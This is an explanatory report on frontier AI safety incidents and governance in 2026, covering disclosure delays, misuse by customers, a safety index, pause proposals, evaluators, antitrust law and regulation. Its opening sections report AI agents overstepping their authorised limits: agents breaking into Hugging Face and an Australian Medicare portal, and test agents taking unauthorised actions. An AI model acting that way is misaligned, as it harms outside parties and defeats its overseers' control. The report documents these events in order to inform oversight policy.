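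ABC7 reported that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which a model found ways around another company's security. Even AISI, whose job is to test other people's models, has published an incident report about an agent that took unauthorised actions during a routine hacking test, so commercial hurry can't be the whole explanation. Hacking tests are dangerous to run, and few organisations yet know how to contain the agents being tested.

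The worst delay was in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but government officials did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

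OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack and that it would notify the owners of other affected services directly. Either it was slow to find the Medicare breach, discovering it only in September, or it knew sooner and failed to notify the affected government as promised. By contrast, Hugging Face, which had already published its own account of an attack, got an answer on the day OpenAI made the connection.

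### Misuse by customers

Developers have also acted against people who try to use their models to do harm. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users.

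In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic called it the first large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Fox Business reported that Claude had infiltrated 30 organisations, but Anthropic said the hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, closed the hackers' accounts, notified the victims and published a report in November.

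That was a decent response, and only a company that still controlled its model could have made it. But the campaign was already under way when Anthropic stopped it, and the victims had to rely on a foreign company to notice that its product was being used to attack them.

Reports like these can't show how much misuse the companies miss. A rise in blocked requests may mean a company has more criminals among its customers, or that it has got better at catching them. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Outsiders find claims of success especially hard to judge in biological research, because many of the people asking dangerous-looking questions are ordinary scientists.

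### The safety index

The broadest comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. A panel of independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gives the panel evidence, gathered partly through a survey it sends to the companies. Grades range from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero).

| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
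|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms (9) | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed, and Mistral came last.

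All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

The index is a better guide to how companies organise and describe their safety work than to how well that work protects people. More than a quarter of its indicators concern information sharing, which gives an advantage to companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. Two weeks later, it became public that one of those tests had led to the attack on Hugging Face. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but its overall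 ranking is consistent with a separate 2025 scoring of 12 companies' safety frameworks, which also put Anthropic first.

### Do the companies that warn most behave better?

On the whole, companies that warn more about AI's dangers also do more about them, but mainly in what they test and disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders and staff have given some of the starkest warnings, hold the top two places in the index. Mistral, whose chief executive doesn't believe in AGI, is at the bottom. Wealth doesn't explain the ranking well, because Meta is far richer than Anthropic and has much lower grades.

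Elon Musk is the big exception. He has put the chance of annihilation at up to 20%, which is as alarming as almost anything the other leaders have said, but his company got an F for existential safety, governance and current harms.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had accidents despite warning people about AI. They disclosed at least four break-ins between them that summer, counting only Hugging Face and Anthropic's three victims. But public incidents are a bad way to compare companies. Anthropic's record looked clean until it read 141,000 of its old tests, and a developer that never searched its own would have had nothing to announce.

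In taking these steps, Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos for a while, and OpenAI delayed its most important training. But both companies resumed within weeks or months, and both had loosened their written promises to stop. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

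## Could the developers slow down together, or would governments have to make them?

The three leading developers could probably slow down together for a few months without outside help. A longer slowdown would almost certainly need governments, because a private agreement might be illegal, companies would struggle to check each other's compliance, and developers outside the agreement would catch up. By December 2026, no government had limited the speed of AI development, and no two companies had publicly agreed to limit it themselves.

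### Why nobody wants to go first

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Two competitors would be better off if both slowed down. But if only one does, it loses customers and staff to the other, and the danger barely falls. Each does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, so they end up in a race neither wanted.

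The escape clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks follow this logic. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Scientific American quoted someone who doubted that they all would: "I'm not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down."

Yet Anthropic has now slowed down alone, at least a little. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 people were moving to safety and security work, including several of the company's most senior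 capabilities leads.

Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% that morning, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a share that had dipped below its listing price the week before. But it counts against the idea that market pressure rules out any delay, though a year-long delay would be a much harder test.

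Some people want the companies to go much further. Their slogan is SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". They think a company that may be building something deadly should stop even if its rivals don't, and that its staff should resign and tell the public why.

The blogger Scott Alexander opposes this. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he wrote that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants those companies to build powerful AI well before anyone else, spend their lead making it safer, and release it just before a less careful company would overtake them.

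Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to the nationalist plan, in which the good guys must get there first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also thinks that stopping is the obvious course and that anyone who carries on needs a very good reason.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. He says safety measures take time and money, so a company needs a lead over its competitors to put them in place. If the leading companies paused, he argues, the others would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. The start-up Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

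*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) offers the most practical proposal. A company would stop its frontier training on terms it defined itself, and move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody followed, it would resume training. This answers most of Decker's objection, because the company risks only the time it takes to find out whether others will follow. Irving admits that this would be hard, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

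Anthropic's delay looks like a small version of Irving's pause, except that Amodei has tied the restart to Anthropic's own progress on safety and security. OpenAI and Google therefore gain nothing by slowing down in return.

### A small agreement or a big one

An agreement should be easier with only a few leaders. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, there is a 73% chance that all three leaders will keep it, but only a 39% chance that all nine serious developers will. Three companies can also watch each other more closely than nine can, and each knows that if it cheats, the other two will start racing again. That threat sustains restraint in the two-company racing model described earlier.

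But a small agreement leaves more developers outside it, and the leaders who join can't delay the frontier by more than their lead over those developers. Suppose the developers outside are six months behind and keep going at full speed while the leaders halve theirs. The followers catch up after a year, when the frontier is six months behind where it would have been, and they set the pace from then on. If the leaders stopped completely, the followers would catch up after six months, and the delay would again be six months.

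On public tests, that lead is about four to seven months. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Followers who rely on copying would also slow down once they had less to copy, which would lengthen the delay. But Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and three companies probably can't provide that much time by themselves.

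### From a letter to a plan

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Sceptics pointed out that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American.

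The next call came from employees of several frontier developers, who published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

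The letter was more cautious than its title suggests. The employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

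On 12 September Amodei argued that the time had come to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

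His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

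Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed him within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, according to Parekh. Two days later, Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Supporting an essay commits a company to very little, so a better test is which of the steps rivals then took. OpenAI has taken a version of the first step, but nobody has completed the second.

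### The White House accord

Trump soon made his own agreement with the industry, but it covered auditing rather than the speed of development. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for artificial intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). No one from Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer signed.

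Under the accord, a company that trains and releases frontier models should have four layers of control:

- monitoring of what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes problems

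The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

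The accord is still useful because it covers training, a stage that several companies' own frameworks address only vaguely. But companies can police themselves only if their executives act on internal warnings. On the same day as the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents began hacking outsiders.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

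Amodei's November essay is an outline for a federal law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh summarises its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
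3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A model that reached a set level of capability without matching gains in safety and security could not go further in training or go into use.

Under the fourth and newest principle, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Meanwhile Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time its staff may use the model for safety and security work, but not for research into making future models more capable.

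Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician, is nearly speechless at how inadequate 14 days is in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for people to lose control of AI permanently. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that loss by 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which at least reaches the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wants.

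Even that assumes research stops during the wait, but the older models keep working. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. A company that waits 14 days to use it loses only about two days of progress. If the new model would make research three times as fast, the company loses about nine days by waiting 14, and 60 by waiting 90. A waiting period therefore slows progress only slightly while models improve gradually, and much more during an intelligence explosion, when people would most need the time.

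Anthropic has not reached that point yet, but METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. The day before Amodei's essay came out, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap, Constantin noted.

Somebody would also have to decide when a model was "significantly" more capable. OpenAI has suggested a measure based on perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, and Amodei credits OpenAI with the idea. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but a company can make a model much better at long tasks in post-training without improving its perplexity, so a legal threshold would need other tests too.

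The line between safety research and capability research is just as hard to draw. Training models from human preferences began as safety work and was later used to make ChatGPT. A company that wanted to evade the wait could describe a lot of its research as alignment.

### Who would check?

One company can see when another releases a model, but not what the other's staff are doing with an unreleased one. A very large training run uses a lot of electricity and many chips, so outsiders have some chance of noticing it, but using a finished model to design experiments looks like any other office work. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in the companies, where they could read the records of what the models were doing.

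Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

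Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that the threat of big fines backs every question a supervisor asks. He expects evaluators with desks at Anthropic, who do similar work to its employees for perhaps a fifth of the pay, to end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

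He is right about the law, and Amodei seems to agree, since he wants Congress to require evaluators. The comparison with Enron is less fair. Arthur Andersen earned tens of millions of dollars a year from Enron, while METR's staff took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can also publish what they find. The evaluators' most serious weakness is that either company could ask them to leave.

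| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers of control (White House accord) | Promised by six companies | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | Arranged at Anthropic and OpenAI | The parties to each agreement |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's experiment | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Delay in pre-training | Anthropic, until at least January | Nobody outside Anthropic |
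| Wait of 60–90 days | Proposal | Nobody, unless Congress acts |
| Power to block training | Proposal | Nobody, unless Congress acts |

### Antitrust law

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

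On the public facts, the suit looks weak. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and several executives praising the same essay is not an agreement to do anything. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that such a claim needs facts suggesting that competitors agreed to behave alike, and that similar behavior alone isn't enough.

A real agreement to slow research would be much riskier. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition.

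Even if prosecutors declined to bring an antitrust case, private customers could still sue, and if they won, they would collect three times their losses. Trump's accord gives the companies political cover for their meetings but no immunity. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition seems sensible, because companies could use a "safety" exemption to hide an agreement on prices.

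American courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. Three companies that privately agree to wait 90 days may be breaking antitrust law, but they can ask Congress to make all of them wait. Antitrust law therefore gives anyone who wants a joint slowdown a reason to seek regulation.

### China

Any agreement that lasts longer than the American lead has to include China. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the announcement. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

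Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China had already used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so this is less of a concession than it sounds.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, the White House's written account of a meeting between Xi and Joe Biden in November 2024 included a narrower commitment, in which both leaders affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

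A promise to limit training would be much harder to obtain and to check. Each country would have to let foreigners inspect data centres that also serve its army and its most valuable companies. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping strict export controls on chips. The controls protect the American lead if talks fail, but they also mean that China would have to agree to slow down while it is behind. China would be more likely to agree if it got something in return, such as safety techniques or access to some applications.

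### Who should set the pace?

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why anyone should let the leading company write the rules. A rule that slows every frontier company equally keeps Anthropic in the lead. He points out that Amodei wants the government to require the kinds of testing Anthropic already does, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone going public. Karpf prefers existing tools, such as tougher enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and holding companies liable for the harm their products cause.

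He makes a good case about who should write the rules, but his remedy, liability, is weaker because it can't deter companies from risking extinction. His point about self-interest also applies less to the November plan than to the September one. Anthropic has since given up at least six weeks of its lead, and under the new plan an outside agency could block its training.

Axios reported that Sacks made a blunter charge in December, calling the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, usually by making it too expensive for others to compete. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

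The charge is partly plausible, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to pay for licensed tests and admit evaluators, which a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford more easily. But the rules would not apply to smaller developers until they reached the frontier. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak national rule that overrode the states. The accord Sacks praised also gives the companies more control over their own supervision than Amodei's plan would.

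Other critics think pacing is far too timid. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and the number of signatures soon passed 100,000.

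Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. A ban is also difficult in practice because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. Regulators would have to forbid something they can measure, such as training runs above a certain size, and would sometimes forbid harmless ones. Supporters of a ban can reply that it is reasonable to forbid some harmless runs, and that Amodei's fifth principle needs a measurable threshold too.

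The two positions are closer than they look. Under the fifth principle, a government could stop a model whose safety had not kept up with its abilities. Under a prohibition, nobody could build superintelligence until its safety was widely accepted. The main difference is what happens when experts disagree. Under the principle, Anthropic would probably carry on unless an agency stopped it, while under the Statement it would have to wait. Anthropic's own alignment lead says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, so waiting is easier to defend than carrying on for that step, but harder to defend for the ordinary improvements before it.

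Either approach depends on legislators acting in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to greet another tree.

### What governments can already stop

California has little power to stop AI developers. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can then seek fines but can't halt a model, though his 2025 agreement with OpenAI gives him more power over that company.

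In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill, the RAISE Act, that would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. From January 2027 developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they will face fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

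The US government's power is less clearly defined but stronger in practice. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The ban worked within a day, but it restricted who could use finished models and would not have stopped Anthropic from training another.

The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a model from the market. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test such a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled across the EU. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is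 higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

But the AI Act regulates products, so it generally doesn't cover a model that a company is still developing and has not put on the European market. If an American company trained a dangerous model, used it only for its own research, and filed the right reports, none of these three laws would let a government stop it.
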